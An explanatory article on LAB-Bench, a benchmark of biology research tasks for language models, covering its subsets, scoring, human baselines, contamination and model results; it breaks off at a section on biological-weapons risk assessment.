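# LAB-Bench: testing language models on practical biology research

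## What LAB-Bench tests and how it is scored

LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) is a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions about everyday tasks in biology research, such as finding a result in a paper, reading a graph or planning how to join two pieces of DNA. Researchers give the questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare their scores with those of human biologists. Jon Laurent and eight colleagues introduced the benchmark in a paper, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, released most of the questions in July 2024.

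Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in 2023 to automate science, with backing from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) gave the laboratory ten years to build an "AI Scientist" and described a "Challenge Book" of tasks that such a system should be able to do. The easy tasks included designing primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts) for a routine job, and the hard ones included explaining why one cell in a dataset does not group with the others. Rodriques wrote that AI systems at the time could not do even the easy tasks.

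A good part of the money for turning tasks like these into a public test came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It recommended $2,946,250 over two years for biology benchmarks at FutureHouse, and Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates the award to March 2024. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI because the call for proposals behind it sought benchmarks that would show whether and when AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) could greatly speed up research, and whether they could help someone develop bioweapons.

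In biology the two worries overlap, because many of the skills are dual-use, meaning they are useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. Risk assessors would most like to know the uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. LAB-Bench does not measure uplift, since it scores the model alone. Assessors of weapons risk still adopted it, and US AISI (2024), the American government's AI Safety Institute, was using the questions within about four months of their release.

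FutureHouse designed the benchmark to measure whether a model can perform the tasks that make up research, and its case for doing so had little to do with weapons. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) argued that most science tests for AI measured knowledge instead. A knowledge question might ask what a restriction enzyme does (it cuts DNA at particular sequences), while a task question supplies a stretch of DNA and asks how many pieces the enzyme would leave. A model that has learned the textbook material could still get the task question wrong.

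### The eight subsets

FutureHouse sorted the questions into eight subsets and published about 80% of the questions. The counts of public questions below come from *LAB-Bench* in Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-to-run tests for AI models.

| Subset | What a question asks the model to do | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Find an answer in the text of a particular research paper | 199 |
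| SuppQA | Find an answer in a paper's supplementary material | 82 |
| FigQA | Interpret a scientific figure, supplied as an image | 181 |
| TableQA | Interpret a table, supplied as an image | 244 |
| DbQA | Retrieve information from biological databases | 520 |
| ProtocolQA | Fix a laboratory protocol that contains a planted error | 108 |
| SeqQA | Read and manipulate DNA and protein sequences | 600 |
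| Cloning Scenarios | Plan, over several steps, how to cut, join and copy pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Total | | 1,967 |

Two of the subsets, DbQA and SeqQA, together hold 57% of the public questions, so an average over the whole set would mostly reflect those two. For most purposes, the subset scores are more useful.

Of the LAB-Bench tasks, LitQA2 has the best-documented construction. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports that FutureHouse staff and paid experts looked for obscure intermediate findings in papers from the previous three years. The answer had to be in the body of the paper but not in its title or abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. For the wrong options, writers used plausible material such as other genes discussed in the same paper. They also tried drafts on ChatGPT and searched for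 them on Google Scholar to weed out questions that were too easy. One example, reproduced in *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024), asks which of four base editors (molecular tools that rewrite single letters of DNA) most efficiently makes a certain mutation in human T-cells. General knowledge of biology is not much help with this question, so one has to find the paper.

SuppQA requires searching a paper's supplementary material, which contains extra methods, data and findings in no standard format. FigQA and TableQA require no search because the model receives the figure or table with the question. The difficulty is in interpreting it, and many FigQA questions require the model to identify several elements of one figure and relate them. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LABBench2*, which introduced the benchmark's successor, that this setup was somewhat unrealistic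 because a working biologist first has to find the figure in a paper. DbQA asks for specific entries in biological databases, and some questions require more than one database.

The remaining subsets are closer to laboratory work. A ProtocolQA question presents a written procedure with a deliberate mistake and asks what would correct it. (Laurent and colleagues give a changed incubation temperature as an example from the successor's version of the task.) SeqQA consists of formulaic, textbook-style exercises, such as counting the fragments after an enzyme has cut a piece of DNA, predicting the protein that a sequence encodes, or picking the primers that would copy a given region. A sample question shows four RNA sequences and asks which one a human cell would probably translate into protein most efficiently. The model gets the sequences as text within the question, whereas a biologist would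 normally have to open a file or fetch the right gene from a database.

Cloning here means assembling pieces of DNA into a new arrangement and having cells copy the product. It is a routine but fiddly part of molecular biology. FutureHouse drew its Cloning Scenarios from real laboratory notebooks and expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes for each. There are 41 scenarios, 33 of them public, so each question is worth about three percentage points on the public set.

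### Accuracy, precision and coverage

Besides its ordinary options, a LAB-Bench question offers one that reads "Insufficient information to answer this question". A model that picks it has declined to answer. The scoring therefore has to deal with three outcomes (right, wrong, declined), and it does so with three numbers. Suppose a model faces N questions, answers A of them and gets C right. Then:

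- accuracy = C / N, the correct answers divided by all questions
- precision = C / A, the correct answers divided by the questions the model did not decline
- coverage = A / N, the share of questions the model did not decline

Multiply precision by coverage and the A cancels:

(C / A) × (A / N) = C / N

Accuracy equals precision times coverage. If a model is given 100 questions, answers 40 and gets 30 of those right, its coverage is 40%, its precision is 75% and its accuracy is 30% (0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30). A second model that answered all 100 and got 50 right would have higher accuracy (50%) but lower precision (also 50%). A biologist's preference between the two depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

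For a few LitQA2 questions, "insufficient information" is the right answer, and Skarlinski and colleagues counted it as correct. These answers count toward accuracy but not coverage, so the identity holds only approximately for LitQA2.

One number is not enough to describe a model's performance. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reports results on an open-response version of LitQA2, in which the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without lookup tools never declined a question, so its coverage was 100% and its precision and accuracy were both 17.6%. With web search, precision rose to 76.2% and accuracy to 70.3%, which implies that the system declined about 8% of the questions.

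Scoring by accuracy alone gives a model no incentive to decline a question, because a wrong answer and a declined one both score zero. Narayanan and colleagues changed this when they trained models on LitQA2 and SeqQA, giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining. Under that rule, guessing scores better on average than declining only if the guess has more than a 55% chance of being right.

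Precision has its own weakness, which Rodriques pointed out at the release. On a test of 40 questions, each with four options plus the option to decline, blind guessing would be right a quarter of the time. A model might be able to rule out two implausible options on 10 of the questions. If it declined the other 30 and guessed between the remaining two options on these 10, it would get about 5 right. Its precision would be about 50%, twice what chance would give, even though it hadn't worked out a single answer. Its accuracy would be only about 12.5%. Rodriques reported this pattern on the Cloning Scenarios, where some models beat chance on precision by declining the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones.

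As a remedy, Rodriques recommended writing better wrong options and checking by hand the answers that models give in their own words. FutureHouse had chosen multiple choice because, for most of the subsets, it did not trust models to grade free-text answers automatically. That was reasonable in 2024, but it means that a LAB-Bench score always reflects some elimination and luck as well as the model's skill.

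### The human baseline

FutureHouse paid people with training in biology to answer the same questions, and their score provides a human baseline for interpreting the models' scores. These people could use any tool they had except AI chat, while the models in the first published results had no web search, database access, software for handling DNA or any other tools.

This imbalance matters especially for LitQA2, SuppQA, DbQA and SeqQA, where many questions are nearly impossible to answer without tools. Models trailed biologists on these four subsets in 2024 partly because they didn't have them. Rodriques expected models to do far better with the right tools, perhaps as well as people. FigQA, TableQA and ProtocolQA need no tools, so the comparison is fairer there.

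Skarlinski and colleagues report LitQA2 scores for nine people who held, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had up to a week to complete each 20-question quiz and could use internet search and their institutions' journal subscriptions. Their base pay was $3 to $6 a question. Anyone who scored 80% or more received the same amount again for each correct answer, with smaller bonuses for lower scores. Total pay was usually between $50 and $100 an hour. FutureHouse asked the testers not to use ChatGPT or similar tools but could not enforce this.

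These conditions are generous, and a baseline from motivated people who had a week is more informative than one from hurried volunteers. It is still limited, because the nine participants gave only 266 answers to 248 questions, so the "human" result for nearly every question is one person's attempt.

The human baseline for the Cloning Scenarios is much less reliable. The questions were so laborious that the testers often did not think they were worth the time, and Rodriques warned that the resulting score might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. If so, a model could beat the human score without matching what a motivated biologist would do on a real project. Rodriques thought the problem would get worse as tests got harder, until a "human baseline" might stop meaning much.

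### The private questions

FutureHouse kept 20% of the questions, about 490, private to detect contamination, which happens when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training text. The model can then recall an answer without being able to work it out. If a model does markedly better on the public questions than on private ones of the same kind, it has probably memorized some of the public answers.

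Some LitQA2 answers did leak, first to human testers. In a later round of quizzes, several testers scored above 90% on questions where earlier testers had averaged 66.3%. Skarlinski and colleagues found that websites had copied some of the public questions from the code-sharing site GitHub, so a Google search brought up the answer. They discarded the affected answers. Narayanan and colleagues add that some sites reposted LitQA2 without its canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers find a test and remove it from their training data. They considered it plausible that models had since trained on the questions.

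The private set has also shrunk. FutureHouse had held back 49 LitQA2 questions, but the same researchers published them less than six months later, in December 2024, after using them to test their own systems.

### What FutureHouse said a high score would mean

FutureHouse made two claims about the benchmark, one cautious and one bold. In the cautious one, Rodriques wrote that an AI system must do about as well as people on all the subsets to be valuable as a scientific collaborator or assistant, but that this alone is not enough.

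The second half of that claim is easy to accept, since LAB-Bench doesn't require a model to choose a research question or notice experimental errors other than those the question writers introduced. The first half is more doubtful. A program that searched the literature very well but couldn't read a graph would fail the condition, yet many biologists would presumably still want to use it. The claim makes more sense for a general-purpose assistant, which FutureHouse wanted to build, than for AI tools in general.

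Rodriques went further on the Cloning Scenarios, claiming that high accuracy on them would likely be enough for a system to add value as an assistant to molecular biologists. It might also be necessary, since it is hard to imagine a useful assistant that could not answer them. Accuracy is a more sensible measure than precision here, because a model cannot score well on it by declining most of the questions. But the claim rests heavily on 41 multiple-choice questions, and Laurent and colleagues later acknowledged that each one tests only a narrow aspect of its scenario. In their successor test, a model must give the complete design, including every reagent and step, and software checks whether the plan would produce the intended DNA.

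## Models against biologists on papers, figures and databases

In FutureHouse's first results, from July 2024, every model scored far below the biologists on every task, except that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on TableQA precision. The biologists were still ahead on TableQA accuracy.

Rodriques attributed the gap on LitQA2, SuppQA and DbQA to the models' lack of tools. FigQA needs no tools, but all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored near chance on it, while people did well. Rodriques put this down to weak visual reasoning. FigQA questions require close attention to detail, such as matching a colour in the legend to a curve and then reading off the curve's height.

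If models trailed biologists on the literature questions because they lacked tools, a system with good tools should catch up. FutureHouse tested this almost immediately.

### PaperQA2 and the literature questions

In September 2024 Skarlinski and colleagues presented PaperQA2, an agent that searches the scientific literature, and compared it with biologists on LitQA2. PaperQA2 uses retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which software fetches relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question, so that the model can answer from the text and not from memory. Simpler systems fetch once and then answer. In PaperQA2 a language model decides which of four tools to use next, and it can return to a tool it has already used:

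1. Paper Search turns the question into keywords, collects candidate papers, converts them to plain text and cuts the text into chunks.
2. Gather Evidence ranks the chunks by how close they are in meaning to the question and keeps the top 30. A language model then summarizes each of these with the question in mind and scores its relevance.
3. Citation Traversal starts from papers that have already yielded something relevant and adds the papers they cite and the papers that cite them.
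4. Generate Answer passes the best summaries to a language model, which answers the question or declines.

PaperQA2 drew on an average of 14.5 papers per question. In its most accurate runs, it averaged only 1.26 searches per question. When the researchers made it follow a fixed sequence of searching, gathering evidence and answering, its accuracy fell significantly. They attribute the difference to the unrestricted version's ability to change its keywords after seeing how many relevant papers a search had found.

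Accuracy also fell when the model received the raw chunks instead of summaries. But summaries written by a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, led to worse results than no summaries. Search tools were therefore only part of the solution, because the model also had to understand the text they retrieved.

The human scores come from the group of nine described earlier, and PaperQA2's are averages over three runs of the test.

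| LitQA2, 2024 | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% |
| Biologists | 67.7% | 73.8% |

The difference in accuracy is well within the noise, but the difference in precision is statistically significant and is the basis for the paper's claim of "superhuman" performance on this task. PaperQA2 and the biologists got about the same share of questions right, but PaperQA2 declined 21.9% of the questions, whereas the biologists' two scores imply that they declined only about 8%. As a result, PaperQA2 answered roughly 12% of all questions wrong, and the biologists roughly 24%.

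Making half as many errors is an advantage for a researcher who relies on the answers, but it may not reflect better reading. The biologists earned bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to guess when unsure. If wrong answers had cost them money, they might have declined to answer more often and closed some of the gap in precision.

A second worry is that PaperQA2 might do well only on LitQA2, because FutureHouse had used that test to design it. To check, the researchers wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was finished. PaperQA2's accuracy on these did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the original 147.

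The missing-tools explanation holds up well for LitQA2. Skarlinski and colleagues tested other retrieval systems, including the commercial products Perplexity and Elicit, and all but Elicit beat models without retrieval on both measures. The 2026 results given earlier for GPT-5.4 with and without web search fit the same pattern.

### FigQA since 2024

Progress on FigQA is easiest to follow in Anthropic's system cards, its reports on the abilities and risks of its new models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, with and without a simple tool for cropping images. In April, it reported scores for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

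| FigQA | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.6% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.7% | 89.0% (conditions not stated) |
| Human experts, 2024 | 77% | |

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had surpassed the experts on FigQA. It led by 1.3 percentage points, which would be two or three questions on the public set of 181, but only with the cropping tool. Without the tool, it was 19 points behind. The comparison is still fair, since a biologist who can't read a small label will zoom in. But Rodriques had listed FigQA among the tasks that require no tools, and enlarging parts of the figures raised Opus 4.6's score by 20 points. Some of what looked like poor visual reasoning in 2024 may have been trouble making out small details.

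Mythos Preview scored 79.7% even without tools, slightly above the experts, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of the capability results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Its higher score comes from LLM Stats' *FigQA*, a leaderboard that does not give the test conditions. The model presumably had tools in that run, since it scored lower without them.

Anthropic changed the test between the 78.3% and 89.0% scores, so the increase is not a reliable measure of progress between the two models. It added an environment for running code, with image-processing software, and replaced the model that graded the answers because the old grader had made formatting errors. Anthropic re-ran its earlier models under the new conditions, but LLM Stats still lists Opus 4.6 with its old score. The scores without tools are easier to compare, although the grader changed for those as well.

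These scores are also nearly all for one company's models. The only other entry on the leaderboard is xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, which scored 34.0%.

By September 2026, Anthropic had shifted its focus to other tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four multimodal tests (those using images as well as text), and FigQA is not among them. A likely reason is saturation, which means that models score too high for the test to be useful in comparing them. A model that scores 89% gets only about 20 of the public questions wrong, which leaves little room to measure improvement in later models.

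### Harder questions in LABBench2

Laurent and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Edison Scientific, built a successor partly because AI systems had come close to the maximum score or passed the human baseline on several parts of LAB-Bench. LABBench2 (2026) has 1,912 tasks, most of which are open-response questions.

LABBench2 includes harder versions of the old question families and adds new ones. PatentQA and TrialQA cover the contents of patents and clinical trials. Another new family tests whether a model can judge the quality of evidence. The model must work out why a panel of experts excluded a certain study from a review of the medical literature.

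Every model did worse on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in every task family the two share, by 26 to 46 percentage points. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic tasks, including the change to free-text answers. Part of it must come from the loss of lucky guesses. On questions with four substantive options, blind guessing adds an average of 25 points to the score of a model that can't answer any of them, and less if the model can answer some. Blind guessing alone therefore can't explain even the smallest drop, though guessing after ruling out weak options could account for more. The two benchmarks also use largely different questions, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. The paper reports scores only for models, so it does not show how far biologists' scores would have fallen.

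The figure questions are more informative, because each comes in three versions:

- The model receives the figure as an image, as in the original FigQA.
- The model receives the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the right figure in it.
- The model receives only the question and has to find the paper, then the figure.

The 101 figure questions and 100 table questions are each asked in all three ways. The question writers had to make sure that nothing else in the paper gave the answer away. Differences in performance between the versions therefore come from the extra steps of finding the source and locating the figure or table in it.

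Scores fell at each step. All the models were good at reading figures they were given, and even better at reading tables, but they did much worse when they had to find the paper themselves. Reading figures, on which most models had scored near chance in 2024, was no longer the main obstacle. A biologist who pastes a graph into a chatbot can expect a decent reading of it, but is more likely to be disappointed when asking about a graph in an unnamed paper.

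Web search helped the models a great deal on LitQA3, the successor to LitQA2, where the answer is in the main text. It also helped on supplementary material, but scores there stayed well below those for main text, so finding the right paper is only part of the difficulty. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the variety of file types is the cause, since a supplement may include PDFs, spreadsheets, data files and images.

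Database questions were harder still. For the new version of DbQA, the researchers used a language model to analyse 1,000 recent biology preprints and find out which data sources working scientists use. After adding suggestions from experts, they settled on 43 sources and wrote 86 questions about them. They chose obscure details so that a model could not answer from its training alone. It has to work out how a database is organized, choose the right record from among several with similar names, and extract an exact value. DbQA remained one of the hardest task families in LABBench2, even for models that could search the web and run code.

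Rodriques was right to expect large gains from tools on questions about the text of papers. General-purpose tools have not been enough for databases, and Laurent and colleagues conclude that better reasoning won't be enough either unless models also get better at finding and navigating sources. But their evidence is already somewhat dated. The models they tested included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and the FigQA results show how much can change between one of these models and its successors.

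### Raw laboratory data

Even the hardest version of the LABBench2 figure test uses published figures. Scientists choose the images in a paper because they show a result clearly, but much of what biologists look at in their work is less clear. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on November 6, 2026, OpenAI points out that everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, and argues that tests built on images selected for papers may miss this ambiguity.

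OpenAI's alternative is BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks based on real experiments. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI built it with Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes. The model receives material such as microscope images, instrument readings, photographs of bacterial colonies, and images of gels (slabs of jelly in which DNA fragments separate into bands by size). It has to interpret the data, spot mistakes and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

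GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, earned 66.7% of the available points on average when allowed to reason at length. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. Astra's score is well below the 89.0% that Mythos Preview reached on FigQA. Such a gap would be expected if raw data are harder to read than published figures, but it only weakly supports OpenAI's argument because the two tests differ in tasks and scoring as well as images, and the scores belong to different models.

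DeepTech describes errors that Astra made in two tasks. In one, it had to pick a bacterial colony based on a gel. It correctly identified two patterns of bands but confused their meanings and chose the wrong colony. In the other, it had to count the colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, giving a total about 12% too high. Because these errors partly cancel out, the 12% figure understates how many mistakes it made. OpenAI cautioned that the higher score did not mean the model could make reliable judgements in a laboratory, and said it still needed to improve at reading images, checking controls and using the experimental context.

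## Models against biologists on protocols and DNA sequences

Besides interpreting gels, biologists have to plan the experiments that produce them and work out what went wrong if a gel comes out blank. Three LAB-Bench subsets cover this planning and troubleshooting: ProtocolQA, SeqQA and the Cloning Scenarios.

### Finding the error in a protocol

The writer of a ProtocolQA question takes a common published protocol, changes or removes something so that the experiment would fail, and describes the bad result in the question. An invented example could use PCR, the standard method of copying a stretch of DNA in a test tube. The published protocol might give the enzyme one minute per cycle to build each copy, and the writer might cut this to two seconds. The writer would then state in the question that no copies of the expected length appeared, and include lengthening that step as one of the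 answer options.

FutureHouse's experts, who had internet access, scored about 79% on these questions. In September 2024 OpenAI published scores on the 108 public questions for GPT-4o and for o1-preview, a new model trained to reason at length before answering.

| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% |
| o1-preview, without the final safety training | 74.5% |
| o1-preview, near-final version | 73.1% |
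| o1-preview, released version | 81% |
| Human experts with internet access | about 79% |

The released model leads the experts by about two questions, which is effectively a tie. The scoring also helped the models, at least in the first three rows, because OpenAI asked each question 32 times and counted the most common answer. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) reported that o1, the successor to o1-preview, appeared weaker than the experts on ProtocolQA. The American institute ran the biology tests and used ordinary accuracy. It also raised the human baseline slightly by giving the experts the average score for a guess on questions they had declined to answer.

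The answer format made a much bigger difference than these scoring details. For its assessment of o1, OpenAI (2024) removed the options from the same 108 questions and asked for short written answers. It also gave this open-response version to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score 57%. Both o1 and o1-preview scored below the median but about 8 percentage points above GPT-4o.

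For o1-preview, that is a drop of at least 39 points, from 81% to below 42%. Its lead over GPT-4o also shrank, from about 24 points to 8. Blind guessing can't explain so large a drop. Suppose a model knows the answers to 42% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its multiple-choice score would be:

42% + (58% ÷ 4) = 56.5%

To reach 81%, the model would have to pick the right option on about two-thirds of the questions it could not answer without the options. It probably gets some of these by elimination, and the options may also suggest an explanation it would not have thought of, whereas a biologist with a failed experiment has no list of options.

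The experts' scores also fell, from about 79% to a median of 42%. That comparison is weaker because different people took the two tests, possibly under different working conditions.

The open-response version has also proved much harder to saturate. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that all the models it compared, including the new GPT-5.5, still scored below the experts' consensus. It had changed the consensus score to 54% but not its description of the 19 scientists, so it may have regraded their answers.

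Surprisingly, 16 months of progress did not close this gap. One possible reason is that several mistakes can explain the same failed experiment, so a sensible answer may be marked wrong because it isn't the error the question writer planted. Even the scientists' consensus answers were marked wrong on more than 40% of the questions. Laurent and colleagues faced a related problem in LABBench2. Models tend to suggest several changes at once, so its instructions ask for a single important error.

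OpenAI still uses open-response ProtocolQA but has added a test called TroubleshootingBench, and it was already using the two together for GPT-5.2. ProtocolQA relies on well-known published procedures, so a model that remembers the original could find the error by comparison, without understanding why the step matters. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, and if a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions about each of the 52 protocols, introducing realistic errors such as a poor technique for breaking up a sample. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the reference point for models.

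Another test casts doubt on whether ProtocolQA scores measure a general skill at troubleshooting. BioLP-Bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, also asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, but in short written answers. Ivanov pointed out that two models with similar ProtocolQA scores could be far apart on it:

| | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 48% | 7.1% |

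The gap on ProtocolQA is only about five questions, but on BioLP-Bench GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude. Ivanov did not know why. Multiple choice may explain part of the difference, since lucky guesses help weak models most. But correcting for blind guessing among four options lowers the ProtocolQA scores to about 37% and 31%, which are still much closer than the 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-Bench.

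Comparing models with experts does not clear this up. On BioLP-Bench, OpenAI measured 36% for o1-preview, close to the expert average of 38.4% that Ivanov published. Ivanov's experts were graduate students, whereas the 19 scientists who took open-response ProtocolQA all had doctorates, so "expert level" is a lower bar on BioLP-Bench than on ProtocolQA.

### Exact sequences and software tools

SeqQA's correct answers are less open to dispute. Ordinary DNA software can solve most of its questions almost instantly, but they are awkward for a language model working alone.

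Finding where an enzyme cuts a piece of DNA requires checking every position for the enzyme's target sequence and then counting the letters between matches. A language model processes text in tokens, chunks that often contain several characters, and has no built-in counter. It may correctly describe what the enzyme does and still lose track of the position in the sequence. Cells read protein-coding DNA three letters at a time, so a model that skips even one letter will get almost everything after that point in the protein wrong. People make such mistakes too, which is why biologists use specialized software for this work.

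US AISI measured how much DNA software helps models on LAB-Bench. Its joint report with UK AISI on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covers five subsets: SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios, ProtocolQA, FigQA and TableQA. The models received DNA software only for SeqQA and the Cloning Scenarios, because the human experts had used tools on those two and the software was unlikely to help with the others. The models could write and run Python code, with packages for handling sequences, designing primers and simulating cloning. Staff read the logs of trial runs and adjusted the setup where models kept making the same technical errors.

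On SeqQA, the standard software tools significantly improved the scores of both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Claude, which had no special training for the test, scored slightly higher than the human experts, with 87% accuracy according to Narayanan and colleagues.

In December 2024, the same researchers showed that a much smaller model could reach this level if they trained it. Their system, Aviary, connects language models to software tools and trains them to use these tools over several steps. For SeqQA, the tools could identify the parts of a DNA sequence, fetch genes, design primers and simulate the joining of DNA. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that can run on many laptops. Access to the tools was of little use to it at first, and it solved only 1% of the tasks. The researchers improved its performance in three stages:

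1. **Imitation.** A larger model worked through training questions with the tools. The researchers trained the small model on 2,841 of its successful attempts.
2. **Practice.** The small model then attempted the questions itself. The researchers kept the successful attempts, trained the model on them and repeated the process over eight rounds. This added 14 percentage points to what it had gained from imitation.
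3. **Voting.** On the test questions, the trained model made many separate attempts, and its most common answer counted. Attempts that ended without an answer did not get a vote.

The small model scored 86% with 32 attempts per question and 89% with 945. Voting contributed about 20 percentage points. Narayanan and colleagues report that the agent beat the human experts at a lower cost. They estimate that each attempt cost $0.00066, so even 945 attempts at a question cost about 62 cents, compared with $4 to $12 for a human expert to answer it. An attempt by an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 7 cents, so 32 attempts would cost over $2.

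The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because the small model had trained on 500 SeqQA questions written by the same procedure as the test questions. It could learn the benchmark's conventions, such as numbering the first letter of a sequence 1 when the tools number it 0. It also did better on the training questions than on the test questions, which suggests some overfitting (learning the details of the training examples instead of a method that works more widely). The human experts presumably had no such practice, and they used different tools. Aviary is good evidence that a cheap agent can learn a routine set of sequence exercises, but weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar problem.

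In its tests of o1, US AISI converted 200 SeqQA questions to open-response form, using five kinds of question that had a single clear answer. Even though the models could run Python, they generally scored lower than on the multiple-choice versions. The exception was counting the fragments left by an enzyme, where the options seemed to give little help.

Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. It gave the length of a copied piece of DNA as 380 letters instead of 379. In another question, it gave three fragment lengths as 50, 876 and 74 instead of 49, 876 and 75. Both sets add up to 1,000, so o1 had apparently found both cutting sites but placed each cut one letter too far along. A model that calculates 380 can still pick 379 when it has options to choose from.

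How much such an error matters depends on the task. A biologist checking the length of a DNA fragment on a gel could not see a difference of one letter in 380. But if the same error is in a design that joins two protein-coding pieces, the second half of the protein will probably have the wrong amino acids.

### Planning a cloning experiment

A Cloning Scenarios question may describe several rounds of cutting and joining DNA and ask about the final product, so a mistake at any stage can make the answer wrong. Human experts scored about 60%, typically taking 10 to 60 minutes per question with specialized software.

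OpenAI reported 39.4% for o1-preview without its final safety training and 36.4% for the near-final version. It used the 33 public questions and again took the most common of 32 answers to each. It did not publish the number of correct answers, but the scores match 13 and 12 out of 33, so the two versions were probably one question apart.

With so few questions, the scores are imprecise. If o1-preview did get 13 right, the usual approximation gives:

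- standard error = √(0.394 × 0.606 ÷ 33) ≈ 0.085
- 95% interval = 0.394 ± (1.96 × 0.085) ≈ 0.23 to 0.56

On another 33 questions of the same kind, the model might therefore have done little better than guessing, or almost as well as the experts. The experts' 60% is just outside the interval, but it also comes from few questions and has a wide margin of error. The model was probably worse than the experts, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

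The same problem affects comparisons between models. GPT-4o and both versions of a smaller model, o1-mini, also scored 39.4%. Ties are common when each question is worth three points, though four identical scores out of five is still a little odd. The test did not show the improvement in reasoning that had raised o1-preview's ProtocolQA score so much.

In early testing, US AISI found that DNA software had "no clear effect" on the Cloning Scenarios, though it had a large effect on SeqQA. This may be because the software can calculate the result of a step, but the model still has to choose the right steps and keep track of the pieces. With only 33 questions, the test could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

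In later tests by US AISI, tools raised o1's score only marginally on single attempts. But when the institute ran o1 with tools 20 times on each question and took the most common answer, the model matched the human experts. This method helps when a model finds the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so o1 could evidently solve many of these problems, but not reliably. US AISI did not repeat the exercise on SeqQA because running 600 questions 20 times would have cost too much.

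Laurent and colleagues write that models have since passed the human score on the Cloning Scenarios. They cite 2025 reports from Anthropic and from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. The models have clearly improved, but the researchers repeat the caveat that this human baseline may be too low.

### Checking designs by simulation

LABBench2 has harder versions of all three subsets. Its 125 protocol questions use longer, more complicated procedures, some of them unpublished. In some questions, the model has to find the error in a PDF of the whole protocol.

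For DNA work, the main change in LABBench2 is how it checks answers. Many different pairs of primers can copy the same gene, so checking against a single answer key would be unfair. LABBench2 instead simulates a PCR with the model's primers to see whether they would work. Its sequence test, SeqQA2, has 20 kinds of task with 20 questions each, and checking software for each kind.

CloningQA extends this approach to complete cloning plans. The model writes its plan in a simple formal language, and software checks each component and simulates the whole procedure. With only 14 scenarios, each is worth about seven percentage points, so small differences between models mean even less than on the original test.

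Tools such as code execution substantially improved scores on both SeqQA2 and CloningQA and narrowed the differences between models. Performance still varied widely between skills. When the question supplied the sequence, models did best on tasks that involve the whole sequence, such as measuring its complexity or scoring how well two sequences match. Tools helped especially with calculations, such as the proportion of G and C letters in a piece of DNA. All the models did worst on tasks that require picking out or changing a particular short stretch within a longer sequence, including primer design and finding a specified amino acid (a building block of proteins).

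Laurent and colleagues conclude that models are still unreliable with long, exact sequences, even when the operation is simple, and recommend giving them specialized software. Their tests used general tools, mainly web search and code execution, so models might do better with the programs biologists usually use.

How a model received the sequence also mattered. On SeqQA2, models did about as well with a file as with the sequence pasted into the question, if they could open the file. On CloningQA, where sequences often run to 3,000 letters or more, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files than with pasted sequences when they had tools. A program can read a file directly, but when the sequence is in the question, the model may have to copy thousands of letters into its code without a mistake.

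Models scored very poorly when they had to find the sequence themselves. This is a serious weakness for practical work, because a plan that starts with the wrong gene can pass every check in the simulation and still be useless.

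## What the scores say about help with biological weapons

Troubleshooting protocols and planning cloning experiments are dual-use skills. AI developers can't test for the danger directly by asking people to build a weapon with a chatbot's help, so they use substitutes. LAB-Bench was a convenient one because it is public and a computer can score it. Anthropic also valued its human baselines as reference points.

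### The rule-out argument

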